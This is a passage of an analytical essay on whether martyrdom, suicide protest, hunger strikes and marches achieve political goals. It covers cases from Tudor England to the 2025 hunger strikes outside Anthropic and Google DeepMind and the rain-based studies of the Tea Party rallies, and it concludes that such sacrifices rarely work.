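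Historians can compare successive versions of the story of England's Protestant martyrs. Between 1555 and 1558 the government of Mary I, a Catholic, burned about 280 Protestants at the stake. John Foxe, a Protestant who had fled abroad, collected their stories in *Acts and Monuments*, which he published in 1563 and readers soon called the Book of Martyrs. Christianity Today's *John Foxe* (2008) quotes the historian David Loades, who thinks the book was part of the national myth by its second edition, in 1570.

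The most famous scene in Foxe's book is the burning of two bishops, Hugh Latimer and Nicholas Ridley, at Oxford. Latimer tells Ridley to "play the man" and promises that they will light a candle in England that will never go out. The speech is not in the 1563 edition and first appears in the 1570 edition, fifteen years after the burning. In the ancient account of Polycarp's martyrdom, a voice from heaven also tells him to "play the man". Latimer may have been quoting that account, or Foxe may have added a speech that he thought suited a martyr.

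Foxe also had the state's support. Mary died childless in 1558, her Protestant half-sister Elizabeth succeeded her, and in 1571 the Church of England ordered its cathedrals to keep copies of his book. The historian Eamon Duffy has argued that Mary's campaign was working when she died. If she had lived another twenty years, England might now remember the same 280 people as a small sect, or not at all. Elizabeth's government later executed nearly 200 Catholics, who became martyrs to other Catholics, but England stayed Protestant.

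Opponents can also retell a martyr's death. *The Power of Polemic* (2010) traces how Catholic writers' attacks on the calendar of martyrs in Foxe's book combined with hostility to Puritans to create a lasting stereotype of the people Mary had burned. In the nineteenth century, about three hundred years after the deaths, evangelical Protestants revived Foxe for their own campaign against Catholicism. They put up monuments and sold versions of the book for as little as a penny, and a group in Birmingham took a slide show to schools, according to Tudor Times' *The Book of Acts and Monuments*.

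### Killed by others, or by one's own hand

Christians have usually distinguished martyrs killed by their enemies from people who seek death. *The Martyrdom of Polycarp* criticizes Quintus, who gave himself up voluntarily and then lost his nerve. Tertullian compared Christians to soldiers, who do not want to suffer but will fight when the battle comes.

Whether protesters are killed by an opponent or kill themselves also affects how outsiders respond. A killing by an opponent is the most extreme kind of unequal harm. People who care little for the cause can still object to it, and somebody may have to stand trial. When protesters kill themselves, there is no culprit, and hostile observers find the death easier to dismiss.

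Biggs, whose theory of chosen suffering came up earlier, has collected the main evidence on what he calls suicide protest, in which people kill themselves publicly for a collective cause without trying to harm anyone else. He excludes hunger strikes because most hunger strikers do not commit themselves to dying. For *Dying without Killing* (2005), he searched English-language newspapers and newswires and found 533 cases between 1963 and 2002. He thinks the true number was between 800 and 3,000.

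Biggs argues in *Dying for a Cause—Alone?* that most of these deaths had little or no effect. He also warns that nobody can isolate the effect of the few famous ones, because they always happened alongside demonstrations, strikes or other protest. In the largest wave, in 1990, more than 200 people in India, mostly students from privileged castes, killed themselves or tried to in protest at a plan to reserve more government jobs and university places for lower castes. Despite the scale of these protests, India's Supreme Court upheld the job quota two years later, and it remains in force.

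### South Vietnam and Tibet

The most commonly cited success is South Vietnam in 1963. President Ngo Dinh Diem's Catholic-dominated government was repressing Buddhists, and an elderly monk, Thich Quang Duc, killed himself in protest. Eight more suicide protests followed within five months, and then Diem's generals overthrew and murdered him with American approval. *Self-Immolation in Context, 1963-2012* (Biggs, 2012) compares this episode with the suicide protests by Tibetans in China that began in 2009, and the comparison shows how much depended on circumstances outside the protesters' control.

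The Buddhist protesters in Saigon sought an American audience. Their leaders invited American reporters, and monks chanted slogans in English. The American government paid for Diem's army and thought his quarrel with the Buddhists was distracting him from the war against the communists. Diem also weakened his own position by ignoring American instructions. The deaths embarrassed the American government, which already had reasons to want him gone and the power to remove him.

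Reporters could also work in South Vietnam. When the police beat an American journalist and seized his camera, the American ambassador protested publicly. American papers and magazines circulated freely there, so Diem could not keep the news from his own citizens.

The years after the coup are a harsher test, because the country, the religion and the form of protest all stayed the same. The Buddhist movement turned against the war, and Washington became hostile because it wanted to win. Biggs's survey lists 92 suicide protests in Vietnam up to 2002, so more than 80 came after the nine of 1963. These protests did not end the war, which went on until the communists won in 1975. The new government then suppressed the monasteries.

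None of the conditions of 1963 held in Tibet. Dorjee and French-Griette (2022) count about 160 self-immolations there between 2011 and 2018. Western newspapers were sympathetic, but Western governments had no leverage over China comparable to America's over Diem. The Chinese authorities could keep the news from the Han majority, who had little sympathy for Tibetan demands anyway. Most of the messages the dead left were addressed to other Tibetans, and few outsiders read them.

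The Chinese state used the deaths for its own purposes. After one death in 2011, courts sentenced three monks to between 10 and 13 years in prison for allegedly assisting in it, and state television later broadcast interviews with convicted monks. China did not soften its policy in Tibet.

The Chinese government had already used a suicide protest to turn people against a movement. In January 2001 five followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in 1999, set out to kill themselves in Beijing, and two more tried to join them. One had brought a 12-year-old daughter. Officials first suppressed the story, then realised that it could help them. State television showed the injured child for almost a month, and an anonymous official told the *Washington Post* that people who had thought the ban foolish changed their minds. The government greatly increased its repression, including torture,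 and within six months Falun Gong had practically ceased to exist as a movement inside China.

| Episode | Who could act on the protest | Press access | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Vietnam, 1963 | The United States, which funded the government and was losing patience with it | Foreign reporters present, foreign papers on sale | A coup with American approval; the war continued |
| South Vietnam, later years | The United States, now hostile to the Buddhists' demands | Still fairly open | No end to the war; suppression after 1975 |
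| China, Falun Gong, 2001 | No outside power | State control of domestic news | Public opinion turned against the movement, which the state crushed |
| Tibet, since 2009 | No outside power | Very little, though some news escaped by telephone | Prison for alleged helpers; no concessions |

It is also hard to tell how much two other well-known deaths achieved. Jan Palach, a student, died in 1969 in protest at the Soviet occupation of Czechoslovakia, but his death did not end it. Demonstrations on the twentieth anniversary of his death preceded the fall of the communist government, and New Statesman (2012) credits them with starting the revolution. But communist governments also fell that year in Poland, Hungary and East Germany, so Czechoslovakia's would very probably have fallen anyway. Dorjee and French-Griette say that the death of the street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi sparked the Tunisian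 revolution of 2011. He seems to have been protesting against his own treatment by officials, which would put him outside Biggs's definition. Tunisians already had many grievances against their government, and the democracy that followed lasted about ten years.

Suicide protest also leads to more deaths of the same kind. From 1963 to 1970, the annual rate that Biggs found in newspapers was seventeen times as high as in the previous four decades, and eight times as high excluding South Vietnam. Biggs concludes that once supporters approve of such a death, it becomes a model for others. A movement that honours one can therefore expect more, whether or not the cause gains anything.

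### Activists whom opponents killed

Environmental movements have had martyrs of both kinds. The four best-known martyrs killed by opponents each had some effect on policy or public attention, but much of the change that followed their deaths had already begun.

Chico Mendes led a union of rubber tappers in the Brazilian Amazon, who were losing the forest they lived off to cattle ranchers. A rancher's son shot him in December 1988. In 1990 Brazil began to create extractive reserves, where local people may harvest rubber and nuts but nobody may clear the forest for pasture, and named one, of almost a million hectares, after him. The rubber tappers had proposed such reserves in 1985, three years before his death, and the land-reform agency had set up a weaker version in 1987. Mendes was also already known abroad. He had won a United Nations environmental award and had helped persuade a development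 bank to suspend a loan for a road through the forest. The murder probably brought the law forward and made the reserves larger, but some reserves would have been created anyway.

Ken Saro-Wiwa, a Nigerian writer, led the Ogoni people's campaign against oil pollution in the Niger Delta. In November 1995 the military government hanged him and eight others after a trial that foreign observers condemned. Commonwealth leaders, who happened to be meeting in New Zealand, suspended Nigeria the next day, which they would almost certainly not have done without the executions. Western governments restricted visas and arms sales but kept buying Nigerian oil, and the dictator, Sani Abacha, stayed in power until he died in 1998. The campaign's main practical success came in 1993, two years before the executions, when Shell stopped pumping oil in Ogoni territory after mass protests. In 2009 Shell paid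 $15.5 million to settle a lawsuit over the executions, while denying wrongdoing.

Dorothy Stang, an American-born nun, helped small farmers in the Brazilian state of Pará defend land that ranchers wanted. Gunmen killed her in February 2005. Within a week Brazil's government sent about 2,000 soldiers to the region and placed nearly 4 million hectares under protection. That was the fastest response of the four, and its timing surely owed a lot to her death. But the plans already existed, since officials can't draw up reserves of that size in five days, and the government had launched its programme against deforestation a year earlier. Forest clearance in the Brazilian Amazon fell by more than 80 per cent between 2004 and 2012. Researchers attribute the fall mainly to satellite monitoring, tougher enforcement and economic conditions.

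Fernando Pereira was a photographer on the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship that Greenpeace was about to sail to a French nuclear test site in the Pacific. French agents bombed the ship in Auckland harbour in July 1985, and Pereira drowned. France's defence minister resigned and France paid compensation. New Zealand became nuclear-free by law in 1987, but its government had won office on that policy in 1984 and had refused entry to an American warship months before the bombing. The bombing hardened New Zealand's position, perhaps permanently. It did not stop the tests, which France continued until 1991, resumed in 1995 and ended for good in 1996.

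In all four cases there was someone to blame, and in three the government cared about its reputation abroad. In Brazil there was also a proposal ready to sign. These cases resemble Saigon in 1963 more than Tertullian's picture of onlookers converting, because almost anyone could be appalled by a murder without changing their mind about forests or oil. An AI company in San Francisco or London has strong reasons to make sure protesters aren't hurt, so campaigners over AI risk are very unlikely to have a martyr of this kind.

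### Two deaths over climate change

David Buckel, a retired civil rights lawyer, took his own life in New York in April 2018 and left a letter connecting his death to fossil fuels. News organisations around the world covered it for some days, and much of the coverage was about his earlier career and his state of mind. New York State passed a major climate law in 2019, but there is no sign that Buckel's death contributed to it. The lower house had passed an earlier version in 2016, and the bill became law after the Democrats won control of the upper house in the 2018 elections.

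Wynn Bruce, a photographer from Colorado, died in Washington in April 2022. He seems to have left no public statement, so reporters inferred his reasons from friends' accounts and his old posts online. Two months later the Supreme Court limited the federal government's power to regulate emissions from power stations. In August Congress passed the largest climate spending law in American history, after more than a year of negotiations that depended on the vote of one senator, Joe Manchin. No participant in the negotiations is known to have cited Bruce as a reason.

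These deaths are the nearest precedents for a campaign about AI risk, because climate change is also a diffuse danger with no single culprit, and climate campaigners are also often frightened of the future. No one has been able to trace a policy change to either death. Both left families and friends grieving. People who feel despair about the future can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans free on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland, at any hour.

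### The martyrs nobody remembers

Wilson Pinheiro, who led the rubber tappers' union in a neighbouring town, was shot dead in July 1980, eight years before Mendes was murdered. Pinheiro's death brought no reserves and little attention outside Brazil. By 1988, Mendes had allies in Washington and was known to journalists. The organising done in those eight years therefore deserves part of the credit that is easily given to his murder alone.

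Survivorship bias is the error of judging a strategy only by the cases that remain visible, which are usually the successes. Judgments about martyrdom are especially prone to it, because a martyr is by definition someone whom others remember.

Few readers could name any of the environmental defenders killed in other countries in 2025. Global Witness, a campaign group that tracks these killings, counted at least 124 land and environmental defenders killed that year, which brought the total killed or disappeared since 2012 to 2,375 (allAfrica, 2026). More than three quarters of those killed in 2025 were small-scale farmers, Indigenous people or people of African descent.

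Even that list is incomplete. Truthout's *Every 3 Days an Environmental Defender Is Murdered* reports that Colombia had the most recorded deaths, 39, partly because it is open enough for researchers to verify killings, while China does not appear. The worldwide figure was lower than the 142 killings and four disappearances of 2024, but allAfrica (2026) warned in a second report that the fall does not show that defenders are safer.

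Brazil's 26 killings were double the previous year's number, and half of the attacks there happened in Rondônia and Pará, where Stang died twenty years earlier. More than a third of the cases worldwide had alleged links to organised crime or contract killers. Loggers and ranchers have had years to see the effects of such killings, and people who pay for murders presumably still expect to gain by them. This suggests that a death does not reliably strengthen the victim's cause.

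Records of suicide protest have the same gap. Biggs says only a handful of the deaths had a tremendous impact. If a handful means ten, that is between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent of his estimated total for 1963 to 2002. Even this figure overstates what the deaths achieved, because it counts changes that may have had other causes and leaves out cases like Falun Gong's, where the movement ended up worse off.

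A death is also more likely to reach the historical record if it happens near reporters. Alice Herz, the first American to die in a suicide protest against the Vietnam War, died in Detroit in 1965 and received much less attention than the two Americans who died in similar protests later that year. In Moscow in 1980, security agents destroyed tourists' film of a death in Red Square, and nobody can now establish whether the death was a protest. Some reports have disappeared by accident. Biggs (2005) found index entries in *The Times* for stories that had run only in early editions before later news replaced them. Neither the archives nor the newspaper has copies of those editions.

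## Hunger strikes: their record, and the fasts outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Hunger strikers publicly refuse food and offer to eat again if someone else concedes. Vanobberghen, Lafaut and colleagues (2022) report in *Between Sympathy, Fascination, and Powerlessness* that several studies have found hunger strikers are not suicidal but will risk their health for a goal.

Hunger strikes carry serious risks even for people who mean to stop in time. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts* lists kidney failure and delusions among the possible effects, and warns that eating again after a long fast can be life-threatening. Fasting can also impair a person's ability to make decisions, including whether to stop.

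### How a fast puts pressure on its target

In pre-Christian Ireland, people with a grievance against a lord fasted on his doorstep, which often embarrassed him into acting. India had a similar custom, dharna, which creditors used to collect debts, according to History News Network (2006).

A hunger strike works by making the target answerable for harm that the strikers do to themselves, even though they could eat at any time. It creates pressure when onlookers, or the targets themselves, blame the harm on the refusal to concede. *Hunger strikes, media and politics* (2016) names two conditions for this. People must take the threat seriously, which they will do only if they think the striker's life matters as much as anyone's, and the striker must have a public to appeal to, at home or abroad.

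Prisons meet these conditions unusually well because the state holds the prisoners, provides their food and has to explain any death. British authorities freed the early suffragette and Irish strikers after a short time, partly because doctors feared manslaughter charges, according to *Forced to Live*.

Biggs treats a hunger strike as a contest in which either side can back down at any point. In the strikes he studied for *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, one side nearly always did. As a rough model, a purely self-interested target concedes if *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the striker carries on until seriously harmed, *B* is the blame the target would then suffer, and *C* is the harm to the target from conceding. That harm includes setting a precedent, because a governor who gives in to one prisoner can expect demands from others.

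When a stranger fasts outside a company's office, *B* is usually small because the company does not have the striker in custody and has no duty to feed them. Strikers could raise *p* only by putting themselves in more danger. They could improve their chances more safely by asking for less, which lowers *C*.

### What researchers have counted

The broadest survey, *Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008), covers hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004, using reports from the *New York Times*, *The Economist* and Keesing's, a digest of world news. It found that the strikes were typically small, brief and relatively successful against the state. The tactic appealed to people with little power and few other political openings, and it mattered a good deal whether third parties took up their cause.

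That is far more encouraging than the record of suicide protest, but news reports are a poor sample. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 strikes win something, and that a newspaper reports half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures. Its archive would contain 100 successes and 80 failures, which gives a success rate of 56 per cent instead of the true 20 per cent.

The bias could also run the other way, because deaths make news. Prisoners in Ireland went on hunger strike thousands of times between 1917 and 1923, yet historians have written mostly about the few who died. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, these strikes usually lasted a few days and often ended in a compromise or a transfer to another prison. Sometimes the authorities gave in completely because they did not want to create martyrs.

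Success is also hard to define. In 2005 a strike at the American prison camp at Guantánamo Bay forced an agreement that the camp would comply with the Geneva Conventions. The prisoners resumed their strike a week later because nothing had changed, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013). An army colonel had agreed to the strikers' requests that year, but a general overruled him. Seven republican prisoners in Northern Ireland also ended a strike in December 1980, expecting concessions that never came. A researcher relying on the first day's news would record both strikes as successes.

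In *Achieving justice by starvation*, a master's thesis at the University of Bergen, Hagesæter (2014) used media reports to study what predicts whether a hunger strike results in concession, surrender, death or a forced end. The thesis used multinomial logit, which estimates how much each factor shifts the odds between several possible outcomes. It found that coalition governments were more willing to make concessions, and that states learned from earlier strikes how to avoid deaths, not necessarily by giving in.

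More surprisingly, strikers had slightly better chances in non-democracies, where one might expect public blame to matter less. Selection may explain some of the difference, because a strike in a dictatorship is more likely to reach the international press if it already has sympathisers abroad.

Belgium shows how much results can vary within one country. Vanobberghen and colleagues report that 1,158 people took part in 15 hunger strikes in Brussels between 2008 and 2015. After a series of these strikes, the government opened a three-month window in 2009 in which migrants without papers could apply to stay on special terms, and more than 40,000 people used it. In November 2014, another 45 migrants went on hunger strike. They lived on sweetened drinks for 64 days and won only a weak promise that officials would give their files priority if they reapplied. Two weeks later, the police cleared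 the building where they had been living. Belgium had coalition governments throughout, so a coalition government was not enough for a strike to succeed.

Only about 30 per cent of hunger strikes take place outside prisons and other places of detention, according to the same article, which takes the figure from Scanlan and colleagues. Most of the evidence therefore concerns people detained by a state, and is of little help in estimating the odds of success against a private company.

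### Five earlier fasts

The table compares five well-known fasts by what the strikers wanted and why their target might have cared.

| Fast | Demand | Target's reason to care | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi, Ahmedabad, 1918 | A 35 per cent rise for textile workers | The mill owners were his friends, and their mills were at a standstill | Arbitration after three days, and later the full rise |
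| Suffragettes, British prisons, from 1909 | Treatment as political prisoners | The state held them and feared a death | Early releases, then force-feeding, then release and re-arrest |
| Irish republicans, Northern Ireland, 1981 | Five changes to prison rules that together meant political status | The state held them, and one was a member of parliament | Ten deaths; some changes to the rules afterwards, but no political status |
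| Climate activists, Berlin, 2021 | A public meeting with the three candidates for chancellor, and a citizens' assembly | An election was weeks away | A meeting with one candidate after the election; no assembly |
| Climate activists, Berlin, 2024 | A statement by the chancellor on how grave the climate crisis was | Little beyond ordinary concern for the strikers | Refusal; the fast ended after about three months |

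Gandhi had the easiest target. He began the fast mainly to stop the workers from drifting back to the mills, and later admitted that it put unfair pressure on the owners because they were fond of him. The workers' strike was also costing the owners money, so it is impossible to say how much the fast added.

The British government kept changing how it dealt with suffragettes on hunger strike. At first it released them after a few days. Then prison doctors force-fed them, which only made them more famous, as History News Network notes. In 1913 Parliament passed the so-called Cat and Mouse Act, which let the government free starving prisoners and re-arrest them once they had recovered. Some British women got the vote in 1918, but the suffragettes had suspended their militant campaign when war broke out in 1914, so the fasts were at most part of the reason.

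In Northern Ireland the strikers' leader, Bobby Sands, won a seat in the British parliament while he was fasting. He died, though supporters had believed that Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, would never let a member of parliament starve to death, Padraig O'Malley recalled in The Kojo Nnamdi Show's *Understanding Hunger Strikes* (2013). O'Malley still calls the strike a success because of the worldwide attention it drew, and it helped Sinn Féin, the republicans' political party, become a serious electoral force. But republican prisoners had won political status in 1972 after a strike in which nobody died, as O'Hearn, a biographer of Sands, points out. The government withdrew that status in 1976, and the 1981 strike, in which ten prisoners died, did not win it back.

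The Berlin hunger strikes are the closest comparison with the AI fasts, since those strikers were also free citizens worried about a danger to everyone. The day before the 2021 election, Olaf Scholz agreed to meet the strikers after it was over, and he did so that November. Two of them later founded Last Generation, which became notorious for blocking roads. In 2024 a different group asked Scholz, by then chancellor, only for a statement. He refused and asked them to stop. Making the statement would have cost almost no money, but that is evidently not enough when the target has no election to worry about and does not want to reward the tactic.

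### September 2025

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, 45, began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He took water, vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. UnHerd reported that he counted the days on a chalkboard. He had also fasted for 14 days in April 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI*.

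On the first day, Reichstadter gave the lobby's security guard a letter asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a meeting. He told the Standard he was demanding that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also demanded that Amodei explain why he thought he had the right to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter said he would keep fasting until Amodei agreed to meet him.

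Shortly before starting his own fast, Michaël Trazzi defended Reichstadter's choice of Anthropic, which may seem odd because the company presents itself as the most safety-minded of the large AI companies. He argued that many of Anthropic's employees cared about safety, so a man starving at their entrance would start more arguments there than elsewhere. He added that Amodei had spoken about the dangers of AI more than other chief executives and would look inconsistent if he ignored somebody who took them seriously. Trazzi thought Reichstadter was much more likely to get a meeting at Anthropic than at OpenAI, where Stop AI's earlier protests had already caused trouble. He also expected fasts to follow at other companies.

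Trazzi fulfilled that last prediction himself a few days later, when he began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, in London. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him. Trazzi asked DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, only to publicly promise the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race now demands of every major AI company. The Standard reported that Reichstadter wanted the same, but his published statement called on Anthropic to stop immediately, whatever anyone else did.

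All three men tried to use the executives' own words against them. Amodei and Hassabis had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Sheremet cited Hassabis's signature when explaining why he was fasting. This was a sensible way to put pressure on companies, which, unlike prisons, have no duty of care to hunger strikers. A company cannot easily call the strikers' fear absurd if its own chief executive has signed a statement expressing it. But it can agree that the danger is real and still maintain that its work reduces it, which is roughly Anthropic's stated reason for existing.

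The fasts lasted from about six days to 30 days, and some of the reported dates are imprecise. Trazzi announced on Thursday 11 September that he had fainted and was stopping on the advice of two doctors. The Standard's reporter learned this on the Friday and wrote that Trazzi and Sheremet had begun six days earlier, which puts the start on 5 or 6 September and Trazzi's fast at about six days. Sheremet, who had planned to fast for one to three weeks, continued until later that month. The Standard's headline put Reichstadter's fast at two weeks when he was on his thirteenth day. He stopped after 30 days, at the end of September.

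The strikes drew some press coverage. Business Insider ran two articles within days, and *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026) also lists The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News. The Telegraph's headline called the strikers "Anti-AI Doom Prophets", according to ArnoldIT's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025). The article itself was more sympathetic, noting that Hassabis and other technology leaders had repeatedly said that powerful AI could endanger humanity, and that some people feared a runaway superintelligence might choose to eliminate humanity.

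Neither company gave the strikers what they asked for. Anthropic had not responded publicly when the Standard published its report, and Reichstadter never got his meeting. Google DeepMind sent reporters a general statement that safety was among its priorities. In January 2026 Hassabis told an interviewer that he would support a pause if everyone else joined it. This is close to what Trazzi wanted, but there is no evidence that the fast influenced Hassabis.

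The same month, Trazzi released a 22-minute documentary about the London fast, which he says had support from DeepMind employees. He then gave up fasting as a tactic but kept pressing the demand at marches. No later hunger strike over AI seems to have drawn as much attention in 2026.

### The argument over whether to fast

During the fasts, Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, published a post in which he praised the strikers' courage but wished they had not started. Samin thinks large movements that use protest well can succeed. But he thought a hunger strike needed a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters and a target who would either give in or look like a villain. In his view, these fasts did not meet those conditions because no AI company would realistically change course for a handful of outsiders.

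*Hunger strike*, from the activists' handbook Beautiful Trouble, describes a similar dilemma for the target, in which the authorities must either release strikers or let them die. Anthropic had no strikers in custody to release, and it could wait.

Trazzi replied that the criticism applied mostly to Reichstadter. He said that DeepMind could meet his own demand, and that he had not tried to make a villain of Hassabis. Samin answered that a hunger strike needs a villain, because it puts no pressure on its target unless the public blames the target for refusing. He also thought the promise would be nearly worthless, since the other companies would never all agree to stop unless the American government made them. He suggested asking DeepMind to call for government action instead.

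Another participant in the debate thought this made the demand clever. If the condition would never come true, the promise would commit DeepMind to almost nothing, but getting it would be a publicity victory for people who want a pause. Both sides had a point. The value of such a promise lies in what the public and other companies learn from it, and in making it easier for the next company to promise the same. DeepMind did not make the promise, probably because, as with Scholz in 2024, conceding to one hunger strike invites another.

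Events have supported Samin on whether the companies would give in. They have also supported someone who told Trazzi before the fast that its logic did not work. This person argued that DeepMind should ignore him if he was not willing to die, and should still ignore him if he did die, in which case he would also lose the chance to do far more good alive. In the sum above, *p* was close to zero and everybody knew it. The strikers' wish to live was greatly to their credit, but it left them with very little leverage.

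Samin's other main complaint was that people who do not already think AI is an emergency learn from a fast only that somebody is very frightened. He thought they needed to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why. He expected the fasts to get little coverage in the United States, and expected that coverage to be more likely to marginalize the strikers' views than to bring them into the mainstream.

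The first half of this complaint is right about the fast itself, since sincerity is weak evidence of danger, but it is less convincing about the coverage. The Telegraph and the Standard both used the fasts to tell readers about the executives' warnings, which is much of what Samin wanted people to hear. Trazzi could reasonably say that there would have been no article without a hunger strike. But neither newspaper gave much space to the reasons behind the warnings, and "doom prophets" is the sort of label Samin feared. Nobody appears to have measured what readers thought afterwards, so his prediction that the fasts would marginalise their cause remains untested.

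Samin said he would change his mind somewhat if any of the coverage went viral in America with a good message. None of it obviously did, although two American outlets, Business Insider and The Verge, covered the strike. He and Trazzi had agreed to look back at the end of the year, and Trazzi presented the film as his answer, but a film by one of the strikers is weak evidence on whether the strike worked.

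Michael Dickens, who had reviewed the research on protest, objected mainly to how certain Samin sounded. Dickens was about 90 per cent confident that large nonviolent protests work, and had seen many people dismiss them despite the evidence. He thought hunger strikes were different enough that this evidence might not apply, so he was very unsure whether they work. This is a fair summary of the research, since the success that Scanlan and colleagues found was against states, and applying it to a company takes a good deal of guesswork.

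Ben Pace, who helps run an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, agreed that the fasts would neither shut down the companies nor cause a major public outcry. He valued them as a step towards treating the danger as seriously as it deserved. He argued that most projects fail but can help people find out what does work, and that the fasts might prepare others to expect large sacrifices over AI. Samin replied that nobody needs to starve to learn this, because newcomers can study the extensive recorded experience of other activists. Palestinian prisoners' experience supports his point, as *Prison Hunger Strikes in Palestine* recommends that prisoners meet before a strike to discuss whether it is needed and whether it can achieve anything in their circumstances.

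Trazzi, who had followed Reichstadter's example in fasting outside DeepMind, had also told a friend that other people might fast if he did, and Sheremet then joined him. By Trazzi's account, employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony stopped to offer support, and he had sympathetic conversations with DeepMind staff. Biggs's account of voluntary sacrifice would predict this effect, in which a fast moves people who are already worried. Samin doubted that any of the employees had changed their minds, and noted that some people at DeepMind had long thought the danger very high and had gone on working there.

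Samin also wrote that the movement "does not need martyrs". None of the three men set out to become one. Experienced organisers of hunger strikes give similar advice, and the Palestinian guidance tells strikers to steer the story away from self-harm because death is never the aim. But Pace questioned Samin's rule against risking one's life. He thought a person could reasonably accept some danger to reduce the chance of human extinction, since only their own life was at stake. Another participant replied that a firm rule was justified because enough people had already died uselessly for their causes, and worried that suicidal people would use talk of extinction to justify dying instead of getting help.

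The rule seems right. The calculation that favours sacrifice depends on the sacrifice having some effect, and the history of suicide protest gives little reason to expect one. A fast can also put other people at risk, because whoever starts it cannot control who copies it. In his reply to Samin, Trazzi had called his and Sheremet's fasts relatively safe because they had been so short, but he fainted within days. The day after Trazzi stopped, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had begun to worry about AI about three months earlier, joined Reichstadter outside Anthropic. She told the Standard that she might begin a hunger strike too.

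## Whether peaceful marches change opinion and votes

Researchers know far more about marches than about hunger strikes. Thousands of marches take place every year, and an election or opinion poll eventually follows, so researchers usually have something to measure. But it is hard to work out what the marches caused.

Marches tend to happen where support for the cause is already growing. Suppose a factory closes in one town and angry residents hold a march, while a similar town keeps its factory and has no march. If the marchers' favourite party then gains five points in the first town and none in the second, the march will look effective, but the closure could have caused the whole gain. Researchers can adjust for income, past votes and anything else they have data on, but not for a change of mood that nobody recorded.

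The most reliable way to test whether marches change opinion and votes would be to choose at random which towns get one. Nobody seems to have done this with real marches, so some economists have instead compared places where it rained on the day of a march with places where it stayed dry.

### How rain stands in for a lottery

Fewer people march in the rain, so if it rains on one county and stays dry in a similar one, the dry county has a bigger march by chance. Comparing how the two counties vote afterwards shows how the extra marchers affected the vote. This is a natural experiment, a study that uses a chance event in place of random assignment.

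Let *V*₁ be the average vote share of the marchers' party in dry counties and *V*₀ its share in rainy ones. Let *M*₁ and *M*₀ be the percentages of the population that marched. The effect of marching is then

*b* = (*V*₁ − *V*₀) / (*M*₁ − *M*₀)

For example, suppose 0.3 per cent of people marched in dry counties and 0.1 per cent in rainy ones, and the party won 51 per cent of the vote in the dry counties and 50 per cent in the rainy ones. Then *b* is 1 divided by 0.2, or 5, so each extra 1 per cent of the population that marches would add five percentage points to the party's share. In practice researchers use a regression, which makes the same comparison while adjusting for other differences between counties.

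The calculation is valid only if rain reduces turnout at the marches by enough to measure, because dividing by a number close to zero gives unreliable results. Whether it rained must also be a matter of chance. Seattle is wetter than Phoenix and votes differently, so researchers compare places where rain was equally likely on that date.

The hardest condition to meet is that rain on the day of a march affects later votes only by changing how many people march. Rain can also make the march miserable and uninspiring, and photographers may stay at home. In that case, *b* includes the effects of mood or press coverage as well as the effect of the number of marchers.

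Neighbouring counties also share their weather. One storm can hit hundreds of counties whose politics happen to be shifting in the same direction, so 2,000 counties provide much less evidence than 2,000 independent observations would. Researchers check for this with placebo tests, in which they repeat the calculation using rain on days when nobody marched. If rain on those days predicts votes as well as rain on the day of the march does, the march probably isn't the explanation.

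### The Tea Party rallies of 2009

The best-known study of this kind concerns the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed taxes and US government spending after the financial crisis. On 15 April 2009, the tax filing deadline, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies across the country. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared 2,170 counties that stayed dry that day with 588 that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain.

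The dry and rainy counties had been similar beforehand. In 2008 Republican candidates for the House of Representatives had won 51.8 per cent of the vote in the counties that later stayed dry and 50.4 per cent in the rainy ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Unemployment was about a percentage point higher in the rainy counties, and the researchers adjusted for it.

In the House elections of November 2010, the Republican share of the vote was 1.55 percentage points higher where the weather had been dry for the rallies, with a standard error of 0.69 (the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate). The published results imply that dry weather raised turnout at the rallies by only about 0.08 per cent of the population. Dividing 1.55 by 0.08 gives an effect of about 19 points for each 1 per cent of the population that marched. The same calculation using vote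 counts gives 12.6 extra Republican votes per marcher.

The study did well on its placebo tests. Rain on 15 April 2009 did not predict how counties had voted in 2008, before the rallies. Madestam and colleagues also tested rain on hundreds of other April days, and almost none showed as large an effect.

Even so, the estimate of 12.6 votes per marcher is hard to believe. At that rate, the 440,000 people in the lower estimate of turnout would have produced about 5.5 million votes, roughly one in eight of the votes Republican House candidates received in 2010. Madestam and colleagues give two reasons why the figure could be too high. Dry weather may have made the rallies more enjoyable as well as bigger, and rain may mainly keep moderates at home, who could be better than committed activists at bringing in other people. Neither problem affects the simple comparison between dry and rainy counties,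 so the 1.55-point estimate is more trustworthy than the per-marcher figure.

The rallies probably gained these votes both by changing people's minds and by getting existing sympathisers to the polls. Republicans won more votes in counties where the rallies were dry, and Democrats did not win fewer, which suggests that the rallies mostly raised turnout. But a national survey in October 2010 suggests that they also changed minds. Strong support for the Tea Party was 5.7 points higher where the rallies had been dry, and the belief that Americans had less freedom than in 2008 was 6.5 points higher.

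Members of Congress from districts where the Tea Party rallies had dry weather also voted slightly more conservatively afterward, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Madestam and colleagues doubt that this happened only because politicians learned voters' views from the rallies. If it had, the effect should have shrunk as other information about voters came in, but it did not. They think personal contact mattered more. Many local Tea Party groups began with people who met at a rally and spent the next 18 months recruiting and raising money.

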